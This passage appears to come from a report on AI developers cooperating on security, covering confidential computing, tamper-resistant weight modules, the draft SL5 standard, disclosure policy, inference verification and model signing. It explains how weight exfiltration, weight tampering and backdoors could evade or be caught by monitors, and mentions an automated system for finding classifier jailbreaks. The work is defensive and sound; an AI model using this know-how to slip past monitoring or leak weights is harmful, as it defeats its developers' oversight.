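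RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for methods that might favour the authors' businesses. The workshop participants scored the projects' importance, but the researchers chose whom to invite and wrote the first list of projects, which is a reason to discount the high rankings of red-teaming specifications and audits somewhat. The authors do not flag confidential computing or the weight module as matching Irregular's services, although Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a paper on confidential computing with Anthropic.

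### Confidential computing and attestation

A company can encrypt its weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the host computer may then be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this, and attestation lets the company check remotely that the protection is in place before sending the decryption key.

In a design of the kind that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5, the process would run as follows:

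1. When the AI chip starts up, a small protected part of it computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of low-level software before that piece runs. It stores these measurements where later software can't alter them.
2. The chip puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer placed in the hardware. The host computer can pass the report on but can't forge the signature.
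3. The owner's checking service confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report is new rather than a recording of an old one, and that the measurements match software the owner has approved.
4. If everything matches, the service releases the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open. The chip shuts the host out of the relevant memory and then decrypts the weights. It encrypts any results before it lets the host back in.

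If an intruder replaces the chip's software with a version that copies the weights to the host, the altered software produces a different fingerprint. The service then withholds the key, so the intruder is left with an encrypted file.

The weights are still unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, so an attacker with physical access and good equipment may reach them. Someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can build in a backdoor that bypasses every later check. Attestation shows only which software is running, so the report will match the approved software even if that software has a flaw.

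A host can also misuse approved software by combining individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights a little at a time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could accept only approved sequences, or that developers could merge operations into larger blocks and test each block for leaks. The first remedy is worth sharing only in part, because a rival would learn very little from the mechanism that enforces a sequence but could learn how a developer runs its models from its list of approved sequences.

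An employee who can add a program to the approved list can get a key released to it. The draft standard therefore requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest of its five staff clearances.

Developers need this technology. Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI has called for extending it to AI chips and that Google DeepMind's safety framework includes it for the company's highest-risk models. It would also let a company run its model on a customer's servers without handing over the weights. But companies are mostly developing it in pairs, Microsoft with OpenAI on one cloud and Amazon with Anthropic on another, and most of the work covers running models rather than training them.

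The best joint project is probably the checking service. Chips from AMD and Nvidia produce different kinds of report, and the industry has no common format, so a developer that uses both needs two sets of checking software. A shared format, with software to verify it and manage the keys, would suit every company and reveal almost nothing about training. It would also reduce each developer's work somewhat when firmware updates change the measurements and someone has to approve the new ones. Each company would still keep its own keys and list of approved software.

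Shared performance tests would also help, because a developer that doesn't know how much confidential computing will slow its models can easily justify putting it off.

### A tamper-resistant module for weights

Confidential computing adds protection to chips that can run almost any program. The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose would only hold a model's weights and run the model. It would have no operating system, no general-purpose instructions and only a narrow connection to the outside. Even the best confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. With the module, an attacker would have only one small device to break.

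The developer would first use attestation to confirm that the module was genuine, then load the weights into memory that the hardware lets it write only once. Prompts would go into a separate area of memory. Fixed circuits would connect the two, so the chip could use the weights to compute an answer but would have no instruction for copying them into the output memory. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. If sensors in the casing detected an intrusion, the module could erase its secrets.

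Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. Those devices contain fairly simple chips, and decades of research have shown which operations they can perform without revealing the key. A weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI processor inside the casing, and nobody has yet done comparable research for AI models. Every answer a model gives reveals something about it, and with enough answers a thief can train an imitation without access to the weights. The module could try to prevent this by returning less information with each answer, adding a little noise or monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

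Leading firms reportedly estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years away. One suggestion is that the module should slow a model down by less than about 10%. It would also need a safe way to install updates, which is awkward for a device designed to resist change.

A joint project makes sense on cost and lead time, but few companies would share the information needed to design the processor with their rivals. A restricted chip, unlike a general-purpose one, can perform only the operations its designers planned for, so developers would have to tell those designers, years in advance, roughly how their future models will work.

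The casing, the intrusion sensors, the attestation and the handling of keys raise no such problem. Developers could agree on a specification for those parts, while each company works privately with a chip maker on the processor. The US government could save them some of the effort. Nevo notes that the government has held back some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, and proposes that agencies license or release what they can. He also wants a government body to run shared facilities where companies could have AI hardware attacked and tested, so that each company doesn't have to build its own laboratory.

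### The SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard is the best example so far of competitors working together on security. The task force behind it started in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an executive track for decision-makers and a technical track for engineers and researchers. By the time Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, the technical track had grown to 100 people. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO, though being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

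The draft is an overlay on the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue, in which many controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in these blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, one control calls for double-door entrances at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft requires them at every entrance and exit of the rooms that hold protected systems.

Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families.

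| Family | Controls | Example of what the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Encryption of data that passes between AI chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tamper protection from chip design through manufacture |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that list the security features a chip must have |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
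| Access control | 4 | Isolation of outside data until it passes screening |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Shielding against stray electromagnetic signals |
| Personnel security | 3 | A sensitivity level for every job |
| Configuration management | 1 | A ban on interactive coding next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to one another |
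| Program management | 1 | Closer monitoring of staff in more sensitive jobs |

Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to an existing NIST guide on supply chains. The others carry most of the new material.

Thiergart and colleagues began with facilities, hardware and workforce because a company can't add these quickly, whereas it could write a missing policy in a month. The protected rooms need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding installed during construction. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. Only staff with the top clearance may enter the protected rooms without an escort, always at least two at a time, so a developer would need a sizeable group of people who had already been vetted.

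The draft is also a good use of joint effort because chip makers can spread the cost of a new feature across every developer that asks for it.

In NIST's catalogue, for example, control SC-7(10) covers exfiltration, or getting data out without permission. It requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. NIST's accompanying discussion suggests methods such as watching for unusual traffic and looking for hidden messages.

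The SL5 guidance turns this into a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold the weights. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an attack goes unnoticed. The developer sets the rate based on the model's size and the expected threat. The guidance also keeps the original control's monitoring as a further defence.

The guidance assumes that the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave the enclave, and it recommends other controls where they aren't. To send less data out, a developer can move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or send out only the model's final answers and not its intermediate reasoning. The draft lists how often to test as an open question.

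A rough calculation shows why the rate is hard to set. For the theft of two terabytes of weights to take at least two years, a developer would have to hold outbound traffic to about 32 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes for each token, the short pieces of text that a model produces, that allows about 8,000 tokens per second for the whole enclave. If each automated researcher wrote 50 tokens per second, the limit would support only 160 researchers, and raising it to support more would make theft faster. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would also need only six months instead of two years.

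A developer that met all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues leave most of the ordinary high-security controls to later versions, which will build on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data. They also require companies to screen outside data for attempts to poison or manipulate a model, but concede that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A solution to either problem would be useful to every developer, so both are good subjects for joint research.

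Other organisations are writing standards for the same buildings and machines. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on the SL5 overlay, an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes another document, a NIST draft on AI data centres.

Some of this variety is useful because the documents aim at different levels of risk. NIST (2026) assumed systems of moderate impact in its January outline of an overlay for predictive AI, far below the level SL5 is meant for. But a chip maker that received four different descriptions of attestation would have good reason to wait for a single agreed version. The documents could avoid this delay by using the same wording for any feature that appears at more than one level.

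### Whether SL5 is possible by 2029

The task force aims to have SL5 ready in 2028 or 2029, but Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL4 will take two to three years and SL5 at least five. If those periods start in July 2026, when they published their agenda, developers would reach SL4 between mid-2028 and mid-2029, around the task force's target date for SL5, and would reach SL5 no earlier than mid-2031.

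The two groups have somewhat different goals, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The task force wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until it switched, a company would avoid the daily inconvenience of SL5, but it would already need the buildings, chips and vetted staff, which account for most of the wait.

The task force also seems to have based its date on when developers might need the protection, more than on an estimate of how long the work will take. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late for that moment without a change of course.

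Companies are also far from reaching the highest security levels. In a talk called *Security*, the task force's lead guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. *Implications of the AI security gap* puts even a reduced version of SL5 at least several years away. In 2025, Nevo thought that the United States would need years to protect its AI systems from hostile states, even if national security already depended on it.

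These are all expert guesses, and none comes with a detailed schedule. AI tools may shorten the software work, but they will probably do less to speed up construction, chip manufacture and background checks. So the estimate of at least five years looks more realistic than 2029 for a whole company, including the sites where it trains its models.

One small site is a more reasonable goal for 2029. Nevo proposes pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. Several organisations could test SL5 components there and learn from the results. The facilities could also house a model found after training to need much stronger protection. Such a facility would still need the hardware with long lead times, but far less of it, and a much smaller vetted staff could run it.

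## Deciding what can be published without helping attackers

A developer that publishes a security method has to assume that attackers will read it. Military cryptography has an old rule for this situation. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". Such a cipher depends on one small secret, the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but designing and distributing a new cipher could take years.

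Engineers call keeping a system's design secret to protect it "security through obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a good design can make it harder to attack, because an attacker must first work out how it functions, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has written about it, and a company that relies on secrecy may have little protection left if its design leaks.

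Kerckhoffs's rule is about how to design a system, and it doesn't require a company to publish everything about the system it runs. At least four kinds of information fall outside it:

- **Keys and passwords.** The rule assumes that these stay secret.
- **Detection thresholds.** A hardware cap on outbound data still works when a thief knows the rate. An alarm that goes off at 50 gigabytes a day does not, because the thief can send 49 and have two terabytes out in 41 days.
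- **Network layouts.** A map of which machines hold the weights, and who looks after them, could save an intruder weeks of searching. The company can't rearrange its network as easily as it can change a key.
- **Unpatched flaws.** A published flaw is useful to attackers immediately and to defenders only once they have a way to fix or avoid it.

### When disclosure helps the defender

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire distinguished the help that disclosure may give attackers from the help it may give defenders. A company has to estimate both.

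| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Publish, as open-source projects do | Publishing makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Share among trusted defenders | Keep secret, as armies do with battle plans |

Swire also explained that a hidden feature is most useful against the first attack. After that, its value depends on how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell one another, and whether the defender changes the feature in between. Thousands of people can probe a public login page every day and share what they learn, so a secret about how it works won't last long. A hidden sensor in the casing of a weight module might stay secret longer, since the module may erase its secrets when a thief sets the sensor off. But a thief who can buy ten modules and practise on them will soon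 learn where the sensor is.

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. His argument starts from how software becomes more reliable with testing.

Suppose flaw *i* turns up at a rate of λᵢ per hour of testing. The chance that it survives *t* hours is e^(−λᵢt). If testers fix everything they find, the remaining flaws turn up at an expected rate of

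*R*(*t*) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt).

A large program has some flaws that are easy to find and others that are extremely obscure. Suppose that about as many take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000, and so on up the scale. The number of flaws with rates between λ and λ + dλ is then (*K*/λ) dλ, where *K* reflects how many flaws the program has. The sum becomes

*R*(*t*) ≈ ∫ (*K*/λ) λ e^(−λt) dλ = *K*/*t*.

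So doubling the testing time only halves the failure rate, because the flaws that remain are the hard ones.

Now take a program with *K* = 5 whose testers have spent 1,000 hours on it. If the code is public, attackers find flaws at a rate of 0.005 per hour, or one every 200 hours. If the code is secret, suppose every search takes five times as long. The testers' 1,000 hours then achieve only what 200 would have, which leaves enough flaws for a rate of 0.025 per hour at full speed. But the attackers also work at a fifth of full speed, which brings them back to 0.005. For any slowdown *s*, the two effects cancel:

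(1/*s*) × *K*/(*t*/*s*) = *K*/*t*.

This result is most useful for showing what happens when one of its assumptions fails, and one almost always does, because a company's own testers can read the code even when outsiders can't. Secrecy then slows only the attackers, whose rate falls to 0.001. Publishing the code raises it back to 0.005 unless outsiders help with the testing. Getting back to 0.001 takes 5,000 hours of testing in total, so outsiders would have to supply 4,000. In general, they must supply (*s* − 1)*t* hours. A popular encryption library may well get that much help, but a program that protects weights on a type of chip that three companies use probably won't.

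Hall and colleagues cite a similar warning from the security writer Bruce Schneier, that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. The formula treats every flaw as fixed the moment someone finds it. If outsiders take a year to supply their 4,000 hours and users take another six months to install the fixes, the program is easier to attack for those 18 months than it would have been if its code had stayed secret.

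Other failures are reasons for openness. A state with an agent inside the company can read the code whether or not the company publishes it, so secrecy leaves that state's rate at 0.005. Every hour of outside testing lowers the rate, and 1,000 hours would halve it. Publishing code is therefore more likely to help against the most capable attackers, who may already have a copy, than against criminals who would never see it unless it were published. AI models that search code for flaws could supply the missing hours of testing cheaply, but attackers can use them too.

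### A test for each part of an output

Most security outputs contain some parts that are safe to publish and others that aren't, so a company should decide part by part:

1. Split the output into pieces that the company could release separately, such as the general method, the code, the settings, the test results, the known weaknesses and the keys.
2. Ask what each piece adds for an attacker who has already read everything in public.
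3. Ask whether the defence would still work if the attacker knew the piece.
4. Estimate how fast the company could repair the damage from a leak. It can replace a key in minutes and a threshold in a day, but a building or a chip takes years.
5. Ask what outside reviewers would be likely to find, and whether anyone qualified would actually look.

| Decision | When it fits | Example from a rate limiter |
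|---|---|---|
| Publish | The piece adds little for attackers, or the defence works anyway | The mechanism that enforces the cap |
| Delay | The piece is dangerous only until a repair is in place | A bug that lets some traffic avoid the cap |
| Restrict | Other defenders need the piece, but it would weaken the defence in an attacker's hands | Rules for spotting disguised weights in permitted traffic |
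| Withhold | Nobody outside needs the piece | The company's keys and its own network map |

A bad answer to the fourth question is also a reason to change the design. If a leak would be serious and the company could not repair it for years, one dishonest employee could cause a disaster even if the company withholds the piece.

Attackers will also combine details from separate publications. Suppose a company publishes that it caps outbound data at 32 kilobytes per second, and mentions elsewhere that stealing its model weights would take two years. Multiplying the two shows that the weights take up about two terabytes. Reviewers should therefore check each new release alongside all earlier ones before approving it.

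A delay in publication needs an end date, or it becomes permanent withholding. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure: they tell the affected company privately, then publish after it has had time to fix the problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how AI companies have departed from this practice for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from revealing them without consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's has similar terms. The older custom was an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still warn other affected companies.

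Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose their own rule, which would treat the parts of a finding differently. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. An independent body would coordinate the timing, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software since 1988, so that no company could suppress a finding indefinitely. Both authors work with outside testers and would benefit from looser terms. But much looser terms are evidently workable, because Anthropic has accepted them for cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5. Anyone can report such a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing is agreed.

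### Anthropic's mock research environment

Two security research projects that Anthropic ran in 2026 show how the test would work. Anthropic published a list of candidate "moonshot" security research projects in February and had started two of them by 2 April. *Previous goals*, an archive of its targets, gives the original plans. It reported the results on 19 October in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

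The first project was a mock high-security research environment, meant to simulate on a very small scale how Anthropic's main work would look under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. The plan included isolated networks, a few limited channels for remote connections, and physical security to match. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

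By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had looked at which systems would take longest to change, listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It had done little on physical security. It now planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments "in the near future".

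That is a more hopeful position than in May, though it covers only running models, not all of research. The update gives no figures for lost productivity, which other developers would need to plan their own isolation.

### How inference verification works

Anthropic's second project addressed sabotage by an intruder who changes a model's weights after training. Anthropic wanted to tie each output to a specific set of weights, so that it could detect output from altered weights.

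One way to do this is to recompute the answer. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then uses a random number to pick one. A checker would proceed as follows:

1. The server records the prompt, the answer and the random numbers, or the seed that generated them. It signs the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
2. A separate machine, with a trusted copy of the weights, takes a sample of these records.
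3. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model together. This is faster than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. For each position, the checker works out which token the trusted weights would have picked with the same random number, and counts the mismatches.

Some tokens from an honest server will fail to match. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Suppose this causes mismatches in 1% of tokens, while altered weights cause them in 3%. In 2,000 tokens, an honest server would have about 20 mismatches and a tampered one about 60. An alarm set at 40 would almost never go off by mistake and would almost always catch the tampering.

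A backdoor is harder to catch because it may change only a few answers. If the checker samples 1% of all answers and the backdoor changes ten of them, the chance of sampling at least one of those ten is about 10%. The company can publish how the sampling works, but attackers must not be able to predict which answers will be checked.

Unlike the recomputation, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the tokens since the server signed them. A server running altered weights could still sign its answers.

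*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same technique, comparing a server's tokens with those of a trusted reference that uses the same random seed and allowing for rounding noise. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to theft in which an intruder hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed such theft more than 200-fold. A stricter approach has the server produce a mathematical proof that it used particular weights, without revealing them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) brought the time for such a proof to under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is still far too slow for a commercial service.

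Anthropic reported in an October update that it had a prototype running on production inference that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures had caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is some evidence that signing can detect small faults, but it doesn't show how well signing would work against an intruder trying to evade detection. Anthropic dropped the project's original name, "provable inference", because it now thinks there are several ways to get high assurance and the old name suggested a narrower approach. Anthropic did not explain in the update which approach the prototype takes.

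### What Anthropic could publish

Applied to the two projects, the test might give these results.

| Part | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of controls for the mock environment | Publish | Much of it probably overlaps with the public SL5 draft, and other developers need it |
| Cost in productivity | Publish | It reveals little about the defences |
| List of controls not yet in place | Delay | It shows an intruder the gaps until Anthropic closes them |
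| Layout of the real isolated systems | Withhold | It is slow to change, and no other company can use it |
| Verification method and sample code | Publish | Similar methods are public, and reviewers may find ways round this one |
| Measurements of rounding noise on particular chips | Restrict | Other users of the chips need them, but they show how much tampering could pass as noise |
| Anthropic's own alarm settings | Withhold | An intruder could stay just below them |
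| Signing keys | Withhold | Anyone who had them could forge records |

Anthropic has so far been more cautious than this and has published only short summaries. It says it redacted parts of the public roadmap for reasons that include protecting sensitive intellectual property and not telling threat actors too much about its current protections. Only the second is a security reason, and readers can't tell which reason applies to a given redaction. Anthropic could label each redaction with its reason at almost no risk.

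All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read the unredacted version, as can its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The redactions may keep details from criminals, but a state that recruited one employee could get the whole document. Anthropic should plan its defences as if the most capable states had already read it.

A third result in the October update needs a different division between what is published and what is withheld. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with the best human submissions to its bounty programmes, the system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic can safely publish those scores, and it plans a longer post. The system itself would be dangerous if attackers had it, so any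 sharing should be restricted, and the jailbreaks it finds should stay private at least until Anthropic has fixed them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI companies also find flaws in systems that no single company owns. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any production system, so publishing them did not give attackers a way to break into one.

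Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing and adopting new ones. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result. Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack takes only a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even when a computer has verified a proof, experts often have to check that the statement it proves is the right one.

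The weaknesses that became public in December affect cryptography already in use. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed such weaknesses, and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying the cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer methods that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

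Withholding the methods is clearly right for now. They would help attackers a great deal, and the fix is slow because organisations everywhere have to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own systems to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Some of the damage would be permanent, because a new cipher can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

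The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is much weaker, because outsiders began to work them out almost at once. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. By the next day Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library, had inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common method, was affected.

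These guesses may be wrong, but they give a capable attacker a good idea of where to look. Ordinary defenders are worse off, because they have to plan expensive work around rumours. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the lack of information is causing panic and could lead to a rushed migration that takes important systems down. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its statement. An official list would probably help defenders more than attackers by now, unless the guesses are badly wrong and a correction would point attackers to the real weakness.

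Outside review is difficult to arrange while the methods are secret. For some attacks, a company could prove its claim without revealing its method by solving a challenge that outsiders set, such as recovering a key from a smaller version of the cipher. This would confirm that a weakness exists, but it would not show how well the attack scales to full-size keys. To assess that, a few independent cryptographers would have to see the work, as Soghoian recommends, and be free to state their conclusions publicly.

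### Whether to slow the research

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration wanted more than careful disclosure and asked the companies to pause this line of work. It was unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

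Later accounts conflict. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, and that new rules might require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might also limit how commercial users can use AI to find such weaknesses. The companies' joint statement mentions no pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed the claim that it had asked for one.

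Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had already argued against a pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to assess a finding and respond, but she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in more cryptography because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. However, Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that independent specialists as well as large companies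 think research controls would harm national security.

The December findings support her main point. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third group, perhaps in another country, could well do the same. A pause would then leave defenders knowing less than their opponents.

Goldwasser's argument is weaker against the fear of theft. A rival state that could not find an attack itself might steal one, and the further the companies develop an attack, the more useful it would be to a thief. Defenders need to know which methods are weak and roughly how much computing power an attack would take, so that they can decide what to replace first. They have much less use for efficient, working attack code. The companies could therefore keep looking for weaknesses without building practical attacks on systems in use, and store the results on isolated machines like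 those Anthropic has been prototyping.

Giving the NSA a first look would also create a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and might prefer to leave a weakness unrepaired. A publication date fixed in advance would limit that temptation, but the joint statement doesn't set one. The companies could tie the release of their methods to the migration's progress, for example by publishing once banks, browsers and major cloud services have switched. Independent cryptographers could review the date if progress stalls.

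## Releasing standards and software openly

Once a developer has decided which parts of a security tool are safe to publish, it has to turn them into something that outsiders can run, check and keep using. Releasing a rate limiter, for example, takes eight steps. Most take a few days or weeks of work, but answering flaw reports and maintaining the code go on for years.

### An open release, step by step

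Engineers first remove passwords, keys, machine names and private settings, along with any code that fits only the company's own systems. Deleting a password from the latest version isn't enough, because version control software keeps every earlier version. Publishing a fresh copy without the history and replacing any key the code ever contained is safer. Removing company-specific code also leaves gaps. If the limiter relied on an internal service to look up which transfers are legitimate, someone has to write a simple substitute and a small test system, or the program won't start for outside users.

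The developer then writes a threat model, which lists the attacks the tool should stop and the conditions it depends on. For the limiter, the developer might write that it protects against theft over the network but not theft on a storage device, and only if nobody has tampered with the hardware that enforces the cap. Writing the threat model takes a few days and means admitting publicly what the tool can't do. Without it, some users will install the limiter to stop attacks it wasn't designed for, and maintainers will argue with researchers over whether a reported problem is a bug.

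The third step is to choose a licence. Without one, copyright law generally stops others from copying or changing the code, so a careful company's lawyers won't let its engineers use it. The AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has sensible defaults: Apache 2.0 for software, CC BY 4.0 for documentation and the Community Specification License for formal specifications. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the code, and it includes a licence to the contributors' patents on it. The developer therefore gives up the chance to charge a rival for the limiter. A copyleft licence would require anyone who distributes a modified copy to share the changes, but it would achieve little here because a rival would run the limiter in its own buildings without distributing it. Documents need licences too, because a company that wants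 to adapt a public standard such as the SL5 draft needs to know whether it may.

Someone also has to own the project's name and its code repository. If the developer keeps both, rivals may hesitate to assign engineers to a project that the developer could close or redirect. A foundation can own them instead and let outside contributors become decision-makers under its rules, but the developer then loses the final say and waits longer for changes it wants. If rivals are sending bug reports but no code after a year or so, and every maintainer still works for the same company, these are signs that the developer made the wrong choice.

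Most users download a finished build of the program rather than compile the source code, so the maintainers should sign each build to let users detect altered copies. Free tools for this exist, and other software projects use them widely. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, the large software distributors Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central adopted Sigstore signatures between May 2024 and January 2025. The main work is protecting the machine that makes the builds, since an intruder there could get malicious code signed with the rest. Neglect is easy to spot because some releases lack signatures or the instructions tell users how to skip the check.

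The sixth step is a private channel for reporting flaws, with a promised response time. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the lack of a good channel means that even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw in an AI system, and many jailbreaks end up on social media. A report to one developer also doesn't alert others with the same problem.

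A channel for reporting flaws is useful only if someone fixes them. When the Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June 2026 to coordinate fixes to open-source code, the chief executive of the security company Endor Labs said that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs is a founding member of Akrites and sells related products, so it has reason to stress the backlog, but AI still seems to be finding flaws much faster than people can fix them. A developer can expect to spend more time on reports than it would have a few years ago.

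The project also needs named maintainers, preferably at least two with different employers, so that it survives if one company loses interest. If two maintainers each give it one day a week, five years of maintenance will take two engineer-years. Unanswered reports are a better sign of neglect than the date of the last release, because a small, finished program may need few changes.

The last step before release is to plan the project's retirement. The plan might commit the maintainers to a year of security fixes after they announce the end, followed by a final notice that points users to a replacement. Someone should keep control of the project's name and signing accounts even after that, because a stranger who took them over could send a malicious update to everyone who still has the program installed.

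### How model signing works

A model can be signed in much the same way as a program, though it may consist of hundreds of very large files. OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, with Google (2025), NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as partners. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published in June, described the signature format separately from the software so that others could write their own programs for it. Version 1.1.1 of the software (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025) came out in October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. Its maintainers label it "alpha", meaning an early version.

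Suppose a developer signs a model made up of 200 files of 5 GB each, one terabyte in total.

1. The software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. With the common method SHA-256, each hash is 32 bytes long.
2. It puts the 200 file names and their hashes in a list called a manifest. The hashes take up only 6,400 bytes.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
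4. If the developer signs through Sigstore, the software records the event in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes all 200 files again and compares the results with the list.

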